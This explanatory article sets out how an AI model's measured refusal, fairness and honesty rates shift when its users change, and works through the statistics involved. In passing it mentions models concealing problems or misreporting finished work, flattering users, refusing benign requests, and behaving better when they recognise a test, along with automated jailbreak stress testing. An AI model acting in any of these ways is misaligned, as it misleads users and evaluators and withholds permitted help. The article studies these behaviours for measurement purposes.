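# How Behavioral Evaluations of AI Models Go Out of Date When Their Users Change

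## What a behavioral evaluation measures, and what it means for one to expire

A behavioral evaluation tests how an AI model tends to act, as opposed to what it is able to do. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers use these tests to estimate how often a model treats people unequally, refuses requests, misleads users or flatters them. The result is usually a rate, such as two failures per hundred responses, averaged over some set of people and requests. The people who use the model and the requests they make can change after the test, even if the model does not.

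Suppose a company sells an office assistant built on a language model, and in March all its customers are software firms. The company samples a few thousand requests that its rules allow and finds that the assistant wrongly declines 1 in 100 of them. A hospital group signs up over the summer, and by September its nurses send a quarter of the permitted requests. Many of these are about maximum doses and dangerous drug combinations, and they look much like questions from someone planning an overdose. The assistant declines 13 in 100 of the nurses' requests and still declines 1 in 100 of the programmers', so the overall rate is now 4 in 100. The company made no mistake in March, and no one has changed the model, its instructions or its filters since.

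The *prompt population* is the set of people, queries and conversation contexts that reach a model in a given place and period, along with how often each occurs. The *mix* is the share of each kind of user or query in that population. A *conditional rate* is how often a behavior occurs within one kind, such as the 13 in 100 for nurses. A *population shift* is a change in the prompt population between the evaluation and a later date. The shift at the office assistant changed the mix but not the conditional rates.

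### How an evaluator arrives at a rate

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tests of this kind propensity evaluations. Capability evaluations, which measure performance on tasks, follow much the same procedure.

The evaluator assembles a set of test items, which may be questions, requests or the openings of conversations. These may be handwritten, machine-written or real messages from users. The model then answers every item, often several times, because it can give different replies to the same prompt. A grader labels each reply. Because there are thousands of replies to read, the grader is usually a second language model. It works from a rubric, a written list of what earns each score. The Network advises evaluators to check the grader's labels against human judgments on a representative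 sample. The rate is the share of replies labeled as failing.

Most published tests follow this pattern. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard test sets that many evaluators reuse. A pass/fail proportion was the main or only metric in 166 of them, and 143 relied on isolated exchanges of one message and one reply. Yu and colleagues object to calling such a proportion the "probability" of unsafe behavior and prefer "observed frequency" or "sample proportion". The distinction matters because the proportion of failures on chosen prompts can't be used to estimate failures in use without some knowledge of how often people send prompts like those.

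NIST, the US standards institute, makes a related distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) between benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST discusses right and wrong answers, but the distinction also applies to refusals or flattery. A random sample of March traffic supports conclusions about all March traffic, with a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows. However large the sample, extending those conclusions to September requires assuming that September's users and requests resemble March's.

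### Fairness, refusal and honesty

A common way to test fairness is to send the same request under two names. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) did this in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, which studied fairness toward the person using the chatbot. Most earlier work had looked at fairness toward people whom a system ranks for loans or jobs. The researchers took real first messages and had the model reply to each under two different user names, such as Mary and John. A language model judged whether the pair of replies reinforced a harmful stereotype, for example by steering Mary toward nursing and John toward medicine. Since replies vary at random, John will sometimes get the nursing advice, so the measure subtracts the rate of pairs that reverse the stereotype from the rate of pairs that reinforce it.

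The design limits what the test can show about populations of users. Eloundou and colleagues could not replay a whole chat under a new name, because a different first reply might have led the user to write a different second message. They also note that swapping names misses differences between groups in writing style and topic, since the request stays the same. The result is still an average over the requests the researchers chose to replay.

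Evaluating refusal takes two measurements, because a model that declined every request would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports both how often Claude Opus 5 responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones. Developers call refusing benign requests over-refusal. A stricter term is *false refusal*, which means declining a request that the developer's own policy would allow. If the developer loosens that policy, refusals that were correct can become false even though the model's replies haven't changed.

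Honesty evaluations cover a more loosely related group of behaviors. The failures tracked in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) include fabricating facts, concealing uncertainty and misrepresenting whether work is complete. Some of these are simple to test. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release, gives the model a task that would normally need a web search while the search tool is out of order, and measures how often the final message fails to mention the problem. Concealed uncertainty is harder to grade because a confident sentence looks the same whether or not the model's reasoning was full of doubts. Grading is easier when the grader can read the reasoning.

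*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or praising a user beyond what the facts support. Anthropic tracks it separately from hallucination, which means producing false statements, but it is also an honesty failure because the user can end up with a false belief about a plan or a draft. An evaluator can measure it by having a simulated user dispute a correct answer and counting how often the model abandons that answer. The result depends heavily on how the user behaves, since the model has no occasion to back down unless the user pushes back.

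### New people, new requests, new ways of conversing

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, separate two sources of change. Existing users may alter their behavior, and new users, often from other places or demographic groups, may begin to use the model. Their baseline is the prompts a developer used to fine-tune the model (train it further on example requests and answers). To judge whether an evaluation is out of date, the relevant baseline is the prompts in the evaluation. These two sets of prompts can differ, since a developer may have trained a model on many questions from nurses but included none in the evaluation.

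The easiest change to picture is the arrival of new users, as with the nurses. New users can make an evaluation out of date even when they ask the same questions as the old ones, if the model answers differently depending on a user's name, dialect or stated occupation.

Existing users can also start asking about new things. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists a major product change, a new tool, a world event, and a change of season as causes. The programmers at the software firms might ask mostly about code in March and then, after a large data breach makes the news, spend a week asking how the attackers got in. Those questions are much closer to the limit of what the assistant will discuss, but a customer list would not show the change because the users are the same.

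The way people converse with a model can also change, even when the topic stays the same. They may write longer chats, argue more with the answers, or use an agent, a program that pursues a task through many steps and sends the model messages on their behalf. These changes alter the context in which the model meets the topic, and Sheahan and Carroll describe a model's behavior as "always conditional on the context that elicits it". A test of single messages covers only how conversations begin. By the user's twentieth message, the model is responding partly to its own nineteen earlier replies and to a user who has been reacting to them. Agent use differs even more from a single-message test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a typical agent's run can involve hundreds of calls to outside tools, many depending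 on files or services that appear nowhere in the conversation.

In practice, changes in who the users are, what they ask about and how they write tend to happen together. Nurses who start using a model are new users who ask about new things, and on a busy ward they may well write in clipped fragments. It is still useful to separate these changes because each requires its own evidence. An experiment that puts new names on old prompts can show that the model treats two people alike when they ask the same thing, but not what happens when one of them asks something else.

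Williams and colleagues mention privacy updates as another cause, one that is easy to misread. An update can change which conversations a developer may sample, which shifts the traffic the developer sees even though the real prompt population may not have changed.

### The model and the deployed system

Users interact with a *deployed system*, which consists of a model's weights (the learned numbers inside it), a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), the tools the model can call, and filters that block some messages or replies. Systems built on the same weights can therefore differ. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of their system card on the forum LessWrong, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Fable has added classifiers (automatic filters). Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos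 5.1, and it expects Fable's classifiers to keep blocking some benign uses out of caution. A false-refusal rate measured on Mythos would not include those blocks, which Fable users would still encounter.

Editing a system prompt can also change what users see, even though the model's weights stay the same. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm less well in some respects than earlier models, and Anthropic addressed much of the problem by updating claude.ai's system prompt.

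It matters whether an evaluation tests a model alone or with its safeguards. OpenAI runs many of the evaluations in the Astra card without the surrounding safeguards, to make sure the model's behavior is acceptable on its own. Sheahan and Carroll measured the system with its full set of safeguards. Both choices are sensible, but comparing a rate from the model alone with a later rate from the full system can't show how a change in users affected the rate, because the safeguards differ too.

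For that reason, isolating a population shift requires an *unchanged model*, meaning one with the same weights, system prompt, tools and filters at both dates. This standard is demanding, and some violations are hard to see from outside. The International Network warns that a provider may change the configuration, or store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money, and that either can alter behavior under an unchanged product name. Adding a tool changes the system and usually also changes what people ask for, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show which change caused the difference.

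The evaluation itself can change too. OpenAI cautions against comparing scores across its system cards because policies, graders and datasets change between them. Yu and colleagues recommend that evaluators record system prompts, grader versions and rubrics word for word. Without these records, nobody can tell later whether the users or the grader changed.

### What it means for an evaluation to expire

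A behavioral evaluation estimates r(M, P₀), the rate at which a model M shows some behavior on P₀, the population of prompts at the time of the test. The evaluation has expired when the unchanged model's rate on the present population, r(M, P₁), differs from r(M, P₀) by more than is acceptable for the decision based on the evaluation, even though the original result still holds for P₀.

The office assistant's March result of 1 in 100 is still correct for March. A manager who uses it in September to describe current service is off by a factor of four, and a hospital administrator who applies it to the nurses is off by a factor of thirteen. Whether the result has expired depends on what they are deciding. The March test is still good enough for a company that promised to stay under 5 in 100 overall, since the company has kept that promise, but not for an administrator making decisions about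 the nurses.

An evaluation therefore does not always expire when the user population changes. Thousands of new users may arrive, but the model may behave with them exactly as it did with the old ones. Two changes in the mix of users may also cancel out, because the overall rate is an average of each group's rate, weighted by that group's share of users. However, a steady overall rate can hide a group for which the old figure has become badly wrong.

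A test can also go bad without expiring in this sense. It can saturate, with every new model scoring near the top. Its questions can leak into training data. A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use, in which case the rate was already wrong on the day of the test. Other rates cannot expire as estimates of everyday frequency because they never were such estimates. OpenAI builds the Astra card's "Production Benchmarks" from difficult real conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and states that their error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". These rates are useful for comparing successive models on the same hard cases.

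### Frequencies and stress tests

Williams and colleagues distinguish two purposes of testing before release. The first is to learn which failures will occur in use and how often, which requires typical prompts. The second is to see how the model responds under stress, in situations that ordinary traffic almost never produces, and this requires prompts as hard as the evaluator can make them. For severe misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, the stress test is meant to find out whether anyone can produce the failure at all.

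OpenAI scores its tests of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model past its refusal training) differently from evaluations that estimate how often a behavior occurs. An automated attacker converses with the model and adjusts its approach based on the answers. The attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the model fails, whereas a frequency estimate would be 0.1%.

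Such a result depends much less on who the ordinary users are. If one sequence of messages reliably extracts a dangerous recipe from an unchanged system, it will still do so after a hundred thousand nurses sign up. The nurses lower the share of conversations that are attacks, and so lower the measured frequency of the failure, but a determined attacker can still choose the prompts that work. Sampling ordinary traffic is also a poor way to find such failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a sample of 1 million.

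Stress tests still depend on the user population in some respects. Finding no successful attack is weaker evidence than finding one, because the result covers only the attackers who tried and the methods they had, and next year's attackers may be better. The expected harm from a known weakness also depends on how many people want to exploit it. But a successful attack shows that a failure is possible regardless of the mix of users, so that finding can remain accurate much longer than a rate measured in the same week, at least until the developer changes the system.

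## Why a fixed model's measured rates move: the arithmetic

The office assistant's overall rate rose from 1 in 100 to 4 in 100 because it is an average, and the September average took in nurses. To write this down, divide the traffic into groups, numbered k = 1, 2 and so on. Let p(k) be the share of requests that come from group k, and c(k) the conditional rate in that group. The overall rate is

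r = Σₖ p(k) × c(k)

For September this gives 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 13% = 4%.

A shift in the mix changes the overall rate r only if the conditional rates differ. With two groups, the change in r equals the change in one group's share times the gap between the two rates, here 0.25 × 12 points = 3 points. With more groups, if a quarter of the traffic shifts between groups and no two conditional rates are more than 12 points apart, r can change by at most the same 3 points.

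The rates of some behaviors vary widely with the type of prompt. Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, cites an earlier finding that toxic prompts draw toxic replies 26 to 101 times as often as other prompts do. If a model gives a toxic reply to 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 10.1% of toxic ones, its overall rate triples from 0.2% to 0.6% when the toxic share of its traffic grows from 1% to 5%. Bouchard concludes that evaluators should not attach a fairness result to a model alone, and defines the unit of evaluation as a "use case", meaning a model together with a population of prompts.

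Software engineers had already faced this problem, since a program also stays fixed while its users change. *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993), by John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories, describes a method for handling it. An operational profile lists the operations a program performs and the probability of each. A bug causes a failure only when someone runs the operation that contains it, so two offices that use the same telephone software differently can see different failure rates. Musa's procedure starts with the customers and works down through types of user and modes of the system to individual functions and operations. Testers then run each operation about as often as they expect users to. Evaluators can't list everything people might type to a chatbot the way engineers can list what a telephone exchange does, so they have to sort inputs into rougher groups,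 and their choice of groups affects the results.

### Splitting a change into two parts

When a rate moves from r₀ to r₁, part of the difference may come from changes in the mix and part from changes in the conditional rates. Demographers had the same problem with death rates, since a town can have more deaths per thousand people than its neighbor simply because its residents are older. In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate the two parts. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023) restate it in modern notation in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*.

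The derivation needs only one group at first. Its contribution to the overall rate goes from p₀c₀ to p₁c₁. Think of each product as the area of a rectangle, with the share as its width and the rate as its height. Making the rectangle wider adds a strip of area (p₁ − p₀)c₀. Making it taller adds a strip of area (c₁ − c₀)p₀. If both happen, there is also a corner of area (p₁ − p₀)(c₁ − c₀), which belongs equally to both changes. Kitagawa's two-part formula gives half of the corner to each. Summed over all groups, it reads

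r₁ − r₀ = Σₖ [p₁(k) − p₀(k)] × [c₀(k) + c₁(k)]/2 + Σₖ [c₁(k) − c₀(k)] × [p₀(k) + p₁(k)]/2

The first sum is the mix part and the second is the conditional-rate part. Kitagawa also gave a three-part version that reports the interaction between the two separately. For the office assistant, the mix part is −0.25 × 1% + 0.25 × 13% = 3 percentage points, and the conditional-rate part is zero.

Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the formula needs only the shares and the rates, not the individual records behind them. A developer could therefore publish two short columns of figures, and outsiders could calculate the split without reading anyone's conversations. Groups can also differ in several ways at once, such as occupation, topic and conversation length. Paglino (2026) reports in *The groupwise decomposition* that Das Gupta extended Kitagawa's method to more than two factors in 1978.

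A nonzero conditional-rate part doesn't prove that the model has changed, because the conditional rate of a broad group is itself an average over narrower ones. Suppose that half of the hospital's requests are about drug doses, and that the assistant wrongly declines 25% of those and 1% of the rest, so the hospital's rate is 13%. In the winter the clerks start using the assistant for rotas and letters, and dose questions fall to a quarter of the hospital's requests. The hospital's rate is now 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 1% = 7%, though the assistant treats every kind of request as before. An analyst who groups requests by customer will see an unchanged mix of customers and a conditional rate that has nearly halved, and may well credit the developer with a fix. Separating dose questions from the rest would show that the whole change came from the mix of requests.

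Narrower groups reduce the problem. If each exact context were its own group, the conditional-rate part would be zero apart from sampling noise, because an unchanged model has fixed chances of giving each reply in a given context. But groups that narrow contain one request each, too few to estimate a rate. A more practical check is to rerun the March prompts on the September system. This holds the mix fixed, so any difference beyond noise must come from the system or the grader.

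When both the model and the mix of users have changed, the size of the mix part depends on whether the analyst uses the old or the new model's conditional rates. For example, an assistant might refuse nurses more often than programmers until an update reverses this, just as the nurses' share is growing. That growth raises refusals at the old rates and lowers them at the new ones. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in real data, using the regression-based relative of Kitagawa's method that economists apply to wage gaps. They compared hospital deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of intensive-care records. At least one of the two parts changed sign with the choice of reference group in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a pretrained transformer. Most of these reversals could have been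 noise, since only 2 and 19 of them, respectively, were statistically significant at the 5% level.

Kitagawa's averaging avoids choosing a direction, but Quintero and colleagues object that averaging two figures with opposite signs hides the disagreement, and they advise analysts to report both directions. If the model is unchanged and the groups are narrow enough, c₀ and c₁ are equal, so the corner term is zero and both directions give the same answer.

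### How many refusals are mistaken

Some rates depend on the mix more strongly than a plain average does. Suppose a model always refuses 95% of harmful requests and 2% of allowed ones. A developer may want to know what share of its refusals are mistaken, for example to decide how many people to hire to review appeals. That share depends on what fraction of incoming requests are harmful.

| Out of 10,000 requests | Half are harmful | 1% are harmful |
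|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 5,000 | 100 |
| Allowed requests | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Correct refusals (95% of harmful) | 4,750 | 95 |
| Mistaken refusals (2% of allowed) | 100 | 198 |
| All refusals | 4,850 | 293 |
| Share of refusals that are mistaken | 2.1% | 67.6% |

A test set with equal numbers of harmful and allowed prompts would suggest that about 1 refusal in 50 is a mistake. In traffic where 1 request in 100 is harmful, about 2 in 3 are. Writing h for the harmful share, the formula is

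mistaken share = 0.02(1 − h) / [0.02(1 − h) + 0.95h]

The result changes so much because the mix appears in both the numerator and the denominator. When h is 1%, the developer would have to cut the false-refusal rate from 2% to just under 1% to bring the mistaken share down to one half. Some fairness criteria depend on the mix in a similar way.

A harmful share of 1% is the right order of magnitude for at least some real traffic. Yu and colleagues took figures from WildChat, a public set of about one million chatbot conversations that users agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024. Violence and extremism made up 0.79% of queries, and sexual content 5.93%. They multiplied each share by the rate at which various models failed to refuse prompts of that type in AIR 2024, a benchmark built from government regulations and company policies. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o failed to refuse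 at nearly the same rate in both categories, 50% for sexual content and 51% for violence and extremism. But the estimated number of unrefused requests per 100 queries was 3.0 for sexual content and 0.4 for violence and extremism.

Yu and colleagues present these as rough illustrations and mention sampling bias in WildChat. Another reason for caution is that the multiplication assumes the benchmark's prompts in a category are about as hard to recognize as the ones people really send. When they aren't, the result is what medicine calls spectrum bias.

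In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978), David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein examined why so many diagnostic tests looked excellent in early studies and then disappointed doctors. One cause was that the early studies used too narrow a range, or spectrum, of patients. If the sick patients are all very sick and the others are all healthy, almost any test can tell them apart. Ransohoff and Feinstein gave the example of the carcinoembryonic antigen test, a blood test that had raised early hopes for detecting cancer. Doctors now use the term "spectrum effect" for the way a test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) change with the range of patients tested, although people often treat both as fixed properties of the test.

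The 95% in the refusal example corresponds to sensitivity, and it is also an average. Suppose that 90% of the harmful prompts in the evaluation were blatant and the rest were veiled, and that the model refused 99% of the blatant prompts and 59% of the veiled ones, for an overall rate of 95%. If half of the harmful requests in real traffic are veiled, the same model refuses 79% of them and lets through 21 in 100, rather than the 5 in 100 expected from the evaluation. The false-refusal rate also depends on the mix of allowed requests. A rate of 2% measured on recipes and holiday plans does not reliably predict the rate for nurses' questions about overdoses.

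### The prime numbers of 2023

A well-known episode shows how heavily a score can depend on which questions are in the test set. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models. On 500 questions asking whether a given number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described GPT-4's result as "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy", and many users took it as proof of a decline they had already suspected.

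Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They tested the same models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, while the June version almost always answered that it was composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In most cases, none of the four versions actually tested the possible divisors. The March version of GPT-4 would list them, state that none of them worked, and conclude that the number was prime.

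The weighted average makes the effect easy to see. Suppose a model answers "prime" with probability g regardless of the number, and let p be the share of primes in the test. Its expected score is

score = p × g + (1 − p) × (1 − g)

If every number in the test is prime, the score equals g, the rate at which the model answers "prime", so a change of default answer that takes g from 97.6% to 2.4% looks like a collapse in accuracy. With equal numbers of primes and composites, both versions would score 50%. About 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, the range of the test, are prime. On a random sample from that range, the March version would score about 13% and the June version about 87%, so the same change would look like a large improvement.

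Those last figures assume pure guessing, which goes a little beyond the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor built their composites by multiplying two primes and excluded any with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't use a shortcut such as checking the last digit. Composites with a factor that small make up most of a random sample, and the March version may have recognized many of them.

The episode involved two versions of each model, and the behavior had changed between them, so it is not a case of an unchanged model whose rate moved. GPT-4's default answer flipped, and the June version also stopped showing its working, even though the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Its average reply fell from 821 characters to 4. The composition of the test made this change in behavior look like a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues also asked 100 sensitive questions that the models were not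 supposed to answer directly, and GPT-4's rate of direct answers fell from 21% to 5%. The questions were the same both times, so a change in the mix can't explain that drop either.

### Reweighting an old result

If the mix of users has changed but the conditional rates have not, an evaluator can update an old result by reweighting it, without running the model again. Suppose the March test had contained 2,000 requests, 1,900 from software firms and 100 from a small clinic trying out the product. The assistant wrongly declined 19 of the software firms' requests and 13 of the clinic's, so the overall rate was 32 in 2,000, or 1.6%. By September, medical users send 25% of requests. The evaluator updates the March rate as follows.

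1. Label each old test item with its group. Here the shares were 95% and 5%.
2. Estimate the new shares from recent traffic, here 75% and 25%. Nobody has to grade any replies for this, only sort the requests.
3. Give each item a weight equal to its group's new share divided by its old share. A programmer's request gets 0.75/0.95 = 0.79 and a clinic request gets 0.25/0.05 = 5.
4. Add up the weights of the failed items and divide by the total weight. The result is (19 × 0.79 + 13 × 5)/2,000 = 4.0%.

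The cost is a loss of precision, because a few items now carry much of the weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, a formula that goes back to the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is the weight of each item. For equal weights it equals the number of items. Here it is about 1,090, so the reweighted test is worth little more than half its nominal size. Even this is too generous. The formula ignores the fact that the heavily weighted items are also the ones whose outcomes vary most. Calculated directly, the standard error of the 4.0% is 0.86 points, where the original 1.6% had a standard error of 0.28. A fresh random sample of about 520 September requests would do as well. Whether reweighting is worthwhile then depends on how hard it is to collect and grade 520 requests.

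Often there are no obvious groups to count. In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reweighted tests of programming ability without using groups. They turned each prompt into a list of numbers representing its content, then fitted one statistical model to the old prompts and another to the new ones. They weighted each old prompt by its estimated probability under the new prompts' model divided by its estimated probability under the old prompts' model. Across four CodeLlama models and nine benchmarks, their predictions of code-correctness scores were off by 1.1% on average and 1.9% at worst. Their predictions of the share of problems solved at the first attempt were off by 2.15% on average.

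That is encouraging, but the scores concern code, and the prompts came from benchmarks, not from changing users. Whether a model refuses a request may depend on a single phrase, and a statistical model of prompts can treat two requests that differ only in that phrase as almost identical.

Shi and colleagues also clip, or cap, extreme weights so that a few prompts cannot dominate the result. Clipping makes the estimate more stable but reduces the influence of the groups that have grown most. If the evaluator in the example caps the weights at 3, the estimate drops from 4.0% to 3.0%.

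Reweighting also works only if a group's new members resemble its old ones. If the 100 clinic requests had all come from a receptionist asking about appointments, the assistant would have declined perhaps one of them. The reweighted rate would be about 1%, with a small margin of error, and no one could tell from the calculation that the assistant would decline a much larger share of the nurses' requests.

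### Groups that were absent from the test

In the original story, the March test contained no medical users, so the nurses' old share is zero and the evaluator can't divide by it in step 3. Shi and colleagues state that their method assumes any prompt that can occur in the new population had some chance of occurring in the old one. Statisticians call this assumption overlap.

When the test set has no requests from a group in the new population, reweighting can give a wrong estimate without any sign of the error. Each programmer's request gets a weight of 0.75, because programmers went from all of the traffic to three quarters of it. If the evaluator divides by the number of items, the estimate is 0.75%, but the average weight of 0.75 shows that a quarter of the new population is missing. Many procedures instead rescale the weights to average 1. The estimate is then 1.0%, the same as in March,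 and the average weight no longer shows the gap. The problem is milder when the group is present but tiny. If 2 of the 2,000 test requests had come from nurses, each would have a weight of 250, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the results for those two requests.

One response is to limit the comparison to what both populations share. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a change in performance into three steps. The first goes from the old inputs to a shared set of inputs, the second compares the old and new conditional rates on that shared set, and the third goes from the shared set to the new inputs. For the assistant, the shared set is the programmers. The first two steps contribute nothing, so the third accounts for the full 3 points. The company can use this to see where the change came from, but only after someone has graded the September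 replies.

Until someone grades the assistant's replies to nurses, the March data support only a range for the overall rate. Programmers contribute 0.75 points. The nurses' rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so they contribute between 0 and 25 points, and the overall rate is between 0.75% and 25.75%. Narrowing that range without new data requires an assumption about how the assistant treats nurses. Grading the replies to 300 nurses' requests would determine their rate to within about 4 points and the overall rate to within about 1.

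### Bounds for a mix that nobody knows yet

Reweighting requires the new mix, which a developer doesn't have before release. The developer can instead ask how high the failure rate could be in any sufficiently large part of the tested population. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) defines this worst-case rate, W(α), as the highest average failure rate in any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α, such as 20%, of the tested population. The subpopulations are defined by chosen attributes of users or requests, such as occupation, age or prompt length.

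We can find it by ranking the population by conditional rate, from highest to lowest, and averaging the rates in the top fraction α. This avoids searching through combinations of attributes. Investors use the same quantity, called conditional value-at-risk, to describe losses in their worst outcomes.

In the test with 1,900 programmers and 100 clinic users, the worst 5% are the clinic users, so W(5%) is 13%. The worst 20% are the clinic users plus 15 points' worth of programmers, so W(20%) is (5 × 13% + 15 × 1%)/20 = 4%, the same as the September rate. A future population counts as a subpopulation of size α as long as no group's share grows by a factor of more than 1/α. For α = 20% that limit is five, and the medical share grew by that factor, from 5% to 25%, so September is the worst case allowed.

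An evaluator can also run the calculation in reverse, by setting a maximum acceptable rate and finding the smallest α that meets it. Li and colleagues call this α a certificate of robustness. If the company can accept a rate of 5%, α is 15% here, which means that every part of the tested population that makes up at least 15% of it has a rate of 5% or less. The company could promise this in March without predicting who would sign up, provided that new users resemble some of the tested ones.

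Because a failure is a yes-or-no event, defining subpopulations by the outcome itself would put the 32 declined requests in a group with a failure rate of 100%, making the bound useless. Li and colleagues therefore first estimate the failure rate conditional on the chosen attributes. They fit a predictor of failure on one part of the data, rank the other part by its predictions, average the worst fraction, and correct for the predictor's errors. They then swap the parts so that every item is used for both purposes. In one of their examples, a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, errors looked quite different when they considered age and race together instead of one at a time. They suggest α = 5% for those data, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

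Protecting smaller groups makes the result less precise. With 2,000 test items and α = 5%, about 100 items determine the result. The error bounds that Li and colleagues prove grow in proportion to 1/α, so halving the size of the protected group doubles the possible error. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of items, so offsetting that doubling takes about four times as many items.

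The bound can be too pessimistic because it allows for mixes that may never occur, so a developer who insists on a small α may reject a model that would have served its actual users well. It can also be too optimistic because, although it covers every mixture of the people and requests in the test, it doesn't cover groups that were missing from the test. The original March sample contained only programmers, so its worst-case rate by occupation is 1% at every α.

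## Which fairness guarantees survive a change of population

Fairness criteria differ in which rates they compare between groups. When the population changes, an unchanged model can therefore keep satisfying one criterion exactly but stop satisfying another. Most of the theory concerns classifiers, models that give each case one of two labels, in settings where someone can later find out which label was right.

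Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to flag patients for a lung scan. *Demographic parity* requires the model to flag the same share of men as of women, regardless of how many in each group are ill. *Equalized odds* requires it to flag the same share of ill men as of ill women (the true-positive rate) and the same share of healthy men as of healthy women (the false-positive rate). *Predictive parity* requires the share of flagged patients who are ill to be the same for men and women.

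### Four kinds of shift

*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) sorts population changes by which part of the data changes: the groups, the inputs, the correct answers, or the link between input and answer. The last two columns of the table follow from the definitions, assuming the model stays the same and nothing else in the population changes.

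| Shift | What changes at the hospital | What stays the same | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | More of the patients are women | The patients within each group | Holds | Holds |
| Label | The disease becomes more common among men | What ill men's records look like, and healthy men's | Can drift | Holds |
| Covariate | More of the men smoke | The chance of illness for a given record | Can drift | Can drift |
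| Concept | A given record now implies a different chance of illness | The records | Holds | Can drift |

Demographic parity survives a concept shift because it doesn't depend on who is actually ill. If the records stay the same, the model flags the same people. Equalized odds can still fail because some of those people were healthy before and are now ill.

Barrainkua and colleagues add that most real shifts are compound, meaning that several of these changes happen together. The table is therefore most useful for working out which change broke a guarantee.

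### When a condition becomes more common in one group

Suppose that 30% of the men and 30% of the women referred to the hospital have the disease. In both groups the model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If π is the prevalence, the share of a group that has the disease, then the share the model flags is

flag rate = π × 0.8 + (1 − π) × 0.1

The model flags 31% of both men and women, so it satisfies demographic parity as well as equalized odds. Then dust from a new factory, which employs mostly men, raises the prevalence among men to 50%. The model now flags 45% of men and still 31% of women.

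Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove the general result in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. If prevalence changes within groups but the records of ill and healthy people in each group keep the same distribution, every group's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same. This is because the model's output depends only on the record and the group, so if ill men's records have the same distribution as before, the outputs for ill men do too. Equalized odds, or any existing violation of it, therefore carries over exactly. Demographic parity does not carry over, because a group's flag rate moves by the change in prevalence times the gap between its true-positive and false-positive rates. Here that is 20 points × 0.7 = 14 points.

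Predictive parity also drifts. Before the factory opened, 24 of every 31 flagged patients (77%) were ill in both groups. Among men, the figure is now 40 of every 45 (89%).

Could a better model satisfy demographic parity both before and after? Asiaee and Aryan show that a useful one generally can't. The two groups' flag rates must move by the same amount, so the prevalence changes have to satisfy

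(change among men) × (men's TPR − FPR) = (change among women) × (women's TPR − FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. With a gap of 0.7 in both groups, the disease would have to rise by the same number of points among women. If it rises only among men, the equation holds only for a model that flags ill and healthy men equally often, which is useless for choosing whom to scan.

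Whether the 14-point difference is a fault depends on why the hospital wanted demographic parity. More men are ill, so a doctor would probably want more of them scanned. Barrainkua and colleagues call the criterion controversial where prevalence differs between groups, for much the same reason. But a regulator who suspects the diagnoses are biased may prefer a criterion that doesn't rely on them. Equalized odds doesn't guarantee that the harm stays evenly spread either. The model misses 20% of ill patients in both groups before and after the change. That used to mean 6 in every 100 men referred and now means 10, compared with 6 in every 100 women.

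### The assumption behind the result

This all assumes that the records of ill men in the new population resemble those of ill men in the original data. Asiaee and Aryan consider this assumption most plausible when a change in underlying risk or exposure causes the shift, as with the factory dust. It is much less plausible when the extra cases come from a new way of finding patients.

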